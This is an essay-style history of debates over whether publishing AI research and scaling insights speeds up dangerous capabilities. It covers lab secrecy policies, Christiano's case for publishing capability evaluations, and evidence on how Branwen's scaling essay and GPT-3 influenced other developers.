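| Proposal | Default | An essay urging people to take a published result seriously |
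|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Keep results internal | Publish only for a specific safety benefit |
| Conjecture | Keep a project secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities | Staff may not reveal the company's interest in using the result |
| Wentworth | Publish most theory | Usually fine, unless the author has a very large following |
| Leake | Publish no ideas about AI | Do not publish |

Leake's argument from numbers is incomplete. A large, well-funded field is more likely to benefit from an idea, but it is also more likely to find the idea soon without help. The effect of publication depends on how much time it saves each side, and it may save the smaller field more.

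Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, criticized strict secrecy more broadly. He thought it assumed that a lone genius would solve alignment, whereas most sciences advance when many people build on one another's work. A trusted circle cannot include the people who will matter later. Einstein was a patent clerk, and he could have discovered nothing if physicists had shared their research only with professors at a few elite universities. Capabilities researchers already share results freely and learn quickly from experiments, so secrecy would handicap alignment, the smaller and slower field.

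Millidge wanted strong evidence before anyone called an idea infohazardous. The idea should advance capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, work on real systems at scale, be unknown to the field, and be of no use for safety research. GPT-3's results might have met this standard before OpenAI published them. Branwen's essay would have failed because researchers could already read the GPT-3 paper, though the argument in 2020 was more about what researchers believed than what they knew.

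One defender of the concept replied that ideas matter here no matter who has them, and that much of a field's later work follows from a few compact ones. Another cited Claude Shannon's information theory, which surprised almost everyone, whereas several groups were close to inventing the transistor. A sceptic asked whether Shannon's theory had brought any practical use of computers forward by even five years. The scaling hypothesis gives some support to both sides, because Branwen could state it in a sentence but testing it took a large team and millions of dollars.

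### Telling people what AI can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that evaluators should publish what existing models could and could not do, especially as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. He had helped start the evaluation team that later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and he wrote the essay at the team's request.

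Christiano accepted that information about AI capabilities would attract investment. But he argued that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that policymakers respond mainly to what AI can do. The people pushing progress fastest already work with the models, so they learn less from a published evaluation than outsiders do. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

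He thought the harm was small partly because speeding up now may slow progress later. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, developers would lose half a day later, because they would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. On these guesses the net effect is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm. But he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, so the net effect could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

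Leake tentatively came to the opposite conclusion about informing the public. He argued that some people who learn that AI is powerful will be frightened, but others will try to build it, and one sufficiently strong builder could kill everyone. The answer depends partly on who is still uninformed. According to Branwen, the doubters in 2020 included the heads of rich laboratories. By 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, so governments and the public had more left to learn than those companies did.

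Conjecture had already criticised Christiano's reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), a reply to his earlier essay on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano had argued that safety researchers cause only a small part of capabilities progress, and that if they held back, people would underestimate AI until a more abrupt change came. Conjecture answered that other researchers don't reliably pick up every good idea, and that removing an overhang means advancing capabilities sooner. Since money and prestige already favour such advances, it wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone justified them as helping alignment.

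Both sides cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Christiano noted that people had discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Conjecture noted that it took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, and that laboratories began training models to use it once it was widely known. Both accounts can be true, since an idea can be easy to find but slow to spread. In that case, publicising the idea may matter much more than discovering it. But Christiano blamed the delay on limited access to GPT-3 and the method's poor early performance, and publicity would not have fixed either.

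Conjecture also argued, less convincingly, that small early gains compound into large ones. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 5% brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.05) years, or about 26 days, whether the discovery comes early or late. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* made this objection and said that people need only estimate how long the field would have taken to make the same progress. Conjecture replied that its graph was only an illustration. Another commenter suggested the argument might work if growth were faster than exponential.

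### What the laboratories publish now

Anthropic has said it considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. In 2023 it said it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested to TIME that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end, but he was making a prediction more than announcing a policy.

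In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the unusual step of publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, the error of its models at predicting text before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

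OpenAI shared the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year. Competitors can learn from this that much faster progress is possible, though not how to achieve it. Wiener thought knowing that something is possible was half of the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the data "at a real cost to itself".

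Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The two competing laboratories had a specific measure to discuss, whereas the LessWrong moderator who promoted Jones's post had only a vague hope of coordination.

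Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, so the run in Branwen's calculation, a thousand times larger, would have taken about 3.1 × 10^26, more than three times as many as any of those models. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But everyone at the frontier now accepts that scale works, so the insights worth hiding are those that help a laboratory get more from the same compute.

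Such methods can make training much cheaper. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model with downloadable weights, using about one-fiftieth of the compute. The training run took about half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost roughly $0.5 million. A published argument for scaling could prompt action only from people who could afford large training runs, but a published recipe like Magic's would let many more people afford to train such models. Conjecture's bans on leaking code and new training techniques, and on revealing which published techniques a company uses, therefore still make sense.

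Anthropic now publishes more about the results of its research than about its methods. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. But when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

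METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acts like Carol, the trusted third party who checks Alice's secret and reports how dangerous it is. Readers still cannot tell how much Anthropic's redactions serve safety and how much they protect its commercial lead, because withholding the same information does both.

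## What the record shows about who was influenced by what

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, showed in 2017 that a network's error falls predictably as it gets more data. Branwen thinks this should have been the most important paper of the year. He says it "sort of got forgotten" because it had no immediate application and researchers were busy with AlphaZero and with Transformers, the network design that GPT-3 uses. If he is right, the main evidence for scaling was public for about two and a half years before GPT-3 and few people cared. But he is judging by how much people discussed the paper, and a paper that gets little discussion can still reach the few readers who would use it.

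### The safety team at OpenAI

The people who did the most to advance scaling at OpenAI were worried about AI risk. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, while still at OpenAI. They then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results.

In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation, Anthropic's founders give two reasons for the scaling research. They wanted to train models on human feedback, but the existing models "weren't smart enough" to learn from it. They also thought forecasting AI trends would get them, and safety, taken seriously. The research was part of the work of the safety team that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had started at OpenAI.

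This partly supports the chain of influence that a LessWrong commenter proposed in 2021, from talk about timelines to scaling laws to OpenAI's larger models. The scaling laws came partly from a wish to predict AI progress and have others believe the predictions. But the founders do not credit the forum, and they were recalling their motives years later, while running a company that holds that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei had already given a reporter a similar reason in 2019, when he said he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. So people who feared advanced AI probably brought it closer, mainly by measuring and building models.

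### The dull paper and the exciting demonstrations

OpenAI tried to limit the attention that GPT-3 received. A senior staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about AGI, though the delay was only months and "doesn't really count". The staff tried to avoid hype in the paper, discussed the model's weaknesses at length, and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied a major result.

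This seems to have worked for six weeks. From 28 May to 11 July 2020, weekly Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Then people with access to the API began posting what the model could do, and searches peaked in the week of 19 July. Twitter mentions rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software. By 29 July the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had devoted a podcast episode to the "buzz", Chen and Chokshi's *16 Minutes on the News #37* (2020). Its introduction mentions that the paper had been out since late May.

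Branwen's argument was already online during the quiet weeks, in the May newsletter that alarmed Jones, but it had no visible effect on public interest. Search figures show that most people became interested only once they could watch the model work, though the figures reveal little about what laboratory heads were reading.

### How quickly other companies followed

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier investigated how GPT-3-like models spread. He defined these as dense text-predicting models trained with at least 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

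He made detailed case studies of nine models, GPT-3 and eight others. Seven of the nine, including GPT-3, were GPT-3-like, and two were clearly less capable. He also identified a different but overlapping set of nine GPT-3-like models that other developers had produced before Meta released OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in May 2022.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
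| GPT-3 | OpenAI | About October 2019 | May 2020 |
| HyperClova | Naver, a South Korean internet company | By May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 |

The others were Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, LaMDA-PT, Chinchilla and PaLM. None was an exact copy of GPT-3. Most developers preferred to change something, such as the size, the language or the training method, which made the result more useful and easier to publish.

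Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to make such models but did not appreciate how useful the models would be or how predictably they improved with scale. This is close to Branwen's claim about conviction, and the timing gives it some support. Nobody announced a GPT-3-like model for a year, although Meta later needed only 78 days to produce OPT-175B, including 33 days of training. But by then Meta had better chips and free software for training large models.

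The case of DeepMind is less clear. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But he also said that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted to use them in alignment research. DeepMind then trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Since DeepMind could finish a model larger than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it had probably not needed much persuading. Irving's move also suggests that researchers who changed employers may have brought some of the insight with them. Irving did not specify whether the organizational push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity, and Cottier could not separate them.

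Google fits the conclusion better. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, said that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether doing so would have been a priority. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did not appear until 2022. But Turc also said that researchers found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. If so, Google's researchers may have understood scaling well enough, and the company had just not decided to pay for it.

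### Six months, more or less

Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. To get there, he first estimated how early GPT-3 had arrived. The average trend in training compute implied that it was about 25 months early. Allowing for the fact that some models used ten times as much compute as the trend predicted reduced this to 2 months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

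0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He then lowered the figure to six months, because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and the leading developers had been getting more interested in language models since 2018. The result depends heavily on the weights he gave the methods. If he had trusted only the second method, he would have started from two months.

He also estimated that, without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months for anybody else to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3. This reuses his first estimate, so it does not corroborate it. Even the top of the range, 18 months, is shorter than the "handful of years" that people on LessWrong were arguing about in 2020.

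Cottier acknowledged that his findings were rough. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts, but he said he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans in 2020. He was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field, and many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition. He also did most of the research before September 2022, so he could not take ChatGPT into account.

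His findings on publicity need the same caution. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that made GPT-3-like models easier or more likely to develop, ahead of donated computing and free software. But he was very uncertain whether this publicity had changed any decision at a leading laboratory. He did not try to isolate the effect of commentary such as Branwen's, which was a small part of it.

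### Did waiting help?

Cottier thought OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. He guessed that the model finished training seven months before the paper came out, and that evaluating it and writing the paper required about three of those months. By the same reasoning, he thought DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. He believed both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much.

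If Cottier's date for GPT-3 is right, OpenAI had finished training the model about three months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January. OpenAI's staff had acted on results they already had in-house. For everyone else, the paper was an early warning. Cottier thought it might have come just soon enough for a well-prepared competitor to match GPT-3, though none did.

The person who spoke to Shevlane said OpenAI's staff waited anxiously, worried that somebody would publish first, which would have been very damaging. Cottier suspected that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to, but lacked the evidence to be sure. DeepMind had less to lose by waiting, since GPT-3 was already public. Irving said DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights (the trained parameters) to limit the spread of things that could do harm "if not aligned further", and Cottier guessed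 that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

For less wealthy developers, the main obstacle was money. Cottier estimated that compute cost $12 million for GPT-3's final training run, more than twice Branwen's figure, and $49 million for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, OPT-175B cost $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million overall. Cottier was 85% confident that only machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, or groups working with such a company, had developed the publicly known GPT-3-like models. Most readers of Branwen's essay could not have afforded to act on it, even if it convinced them.

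EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 and got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied free processors in return for help testing its hardware, but not enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. Sid Black, one of the main developers, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary talent and lacked only the compute.

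A former participant has said that another reason the group stopped at 20 billion parameters was to avoid speeding up the race. Both explanations may be true, but EleutherAI gave up little by holding back if it could not have trained a larger model. Its restraint was also selective, since it had published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

### Readers of the essay

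Sholto Douglas gives the clearest testimony that Branwen's essay changed somebody's work, in Patel's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), a podcast interview. Douglas was a management consultant who did robotics research at night and on weekends. After reading the essay he "got completely scaling-pilled" and decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle images as well as text. He got free computing from a Google programme and asked questions online about how to use it. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed them and recruited him. Patel quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying that Douglas became one of the most important people behind Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT, after only a year and a half in the field.

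This is a real effect on capabilities, but people in 2020 feared a different one, that the essay would persuade executives to spend money. Google was already training very large models by the time it hired Douglas, and it gained a talented employee. That still matters, because Cottier found that expertise was the scarcest resource after compute. But Douglas already thought AI was one of the best ways to influence the future, and by 2022 he could have learned about scaling from many other sources.

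The essay may also have helped to draw people into safety work, as Branwen's newsletter perhaps did with Jones.

Other evidence shows that people read the essay and admired it. In an April 2023 post reproduced on upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, the British investor Matt Clifford says he has probably shared the essay more than any other post. The physicist Michael Nielsen had recommended it a year earlier. Hage (2021) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis* that it was what fascinated him most while he was studying GPT-3. None of the three says that it changed what they funded or built. Patel has introduced Branwen as someone who "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but did not name them. One forum user guessed that the essay influenced John Carmack, the video-game programmer who later founded an AI company.

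None of this testimony comes from anyone who controlled a large laboratory's budget in 2020. The essay also had not won over the field two years later. In May 2022, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" and that most deep learning researchers had no interest in it or were hostile to it.

### Branwen's forecasts and ChatGPT

Branwen's predictions offer some evidence of how much the essay could have done to start a race. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 by his count, he noted that no model had come near it. He was right about published models, but DeepMind must have started training Gopher no more than four weeks later, since the training took 920 hours and finished by the end of the year. His inference that DeepMind did not believe in scaling was therefore already out of date or soon would be, which shows how badly outsiders can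 misjudge a laboratory that delays publication.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* proposed watching whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects", which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and EleutherAI, started to take part. Naver was not on that list, but it was the first company after OpenAI to announce a GPT-3-like model. By this test, scaling had begun to spread within a year.

His prediction that an arms race was unlikely held up better, at least for two years. Companies copied GPT-3 and improved on it, but PaLM, the largest of Cottier's nine, had only about three times as many parameters. Nobody attempted the hundredfold increase that Jones had feared. In 2025 Branwen added "Roughly, yes" in answer to a broader question, whether GPT-3 would start a race in which people casually discussed vast models trained on video, robotics and thousands of tasks. He conceded there that the race came,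 but did not say whether his essay contributed.

In 2022 Branwen made what he later called his "most important wrong prediction". He expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and to use them behind the scenes to improve search results instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Branwen later wrote that ChatGPT had created a "Sputnik moment" and panicked the largest companies into removing their guardrails. In 2020 he had asked whether GPT-3 would be a "Sputnik moment" for any organisation.

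Branwen says that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded to ChatGPT by merging Google Brain and DeepMind and making the new laboratory concentrate on Gemini. According to Branwen, this also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for many different kinds of task. Google did merge the two laboratories in 2023, and the timing fits Branwen's account, but the explanation is his own and he was not inside the company. If he is right, ChatGPT changed the priorities of a company that already knew from training PaLM that scaling worked.

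ChatGPT was also only a modest technical advance. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient web interface. The large companies learned from it how much the public wanted such a product. He thinks nobody, even inside OpenAI, could have predicted this demand, because ordinary people do not know in advance what will convince them.

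A few months after ChatGPT appeared, a LessWrong contributor argued that it had revealed the scaling hypothesis, until then effectively a secret, and set off an arms race. Before that, the contributor wrote, it had been very unethical to do anything that might convince more people of the hypothesis, including building an impressive AI project. The contributor had until very recently told people not to work on AI at all, but now thought they might as well work on it and try to steer it in a good direction.

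Cottier's timeline suggests that scaling was not a secret before ChatGPT, since at least ten models had followed GPT-3 by the middle of 2022. The contributor claimed that ChatGPT convinced Meta's AI researchers, but Meta had released its copy of GPT-3 six months earlier. They may have meant that ChatGPT convinced the researchers scaling would lead beyond human intelligence, which is a stronger belief than thinking a large model is worth building. If so, there was still something to reveal in 2022, and people who publicised scaling before then could have done some harm.

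The contributor also changed their mind only about the danger of spreading the idea. They still thought it was probably bad to work on capabilities at a leading laboratory, because a single large advance could use up much of the time left to make AI safe.
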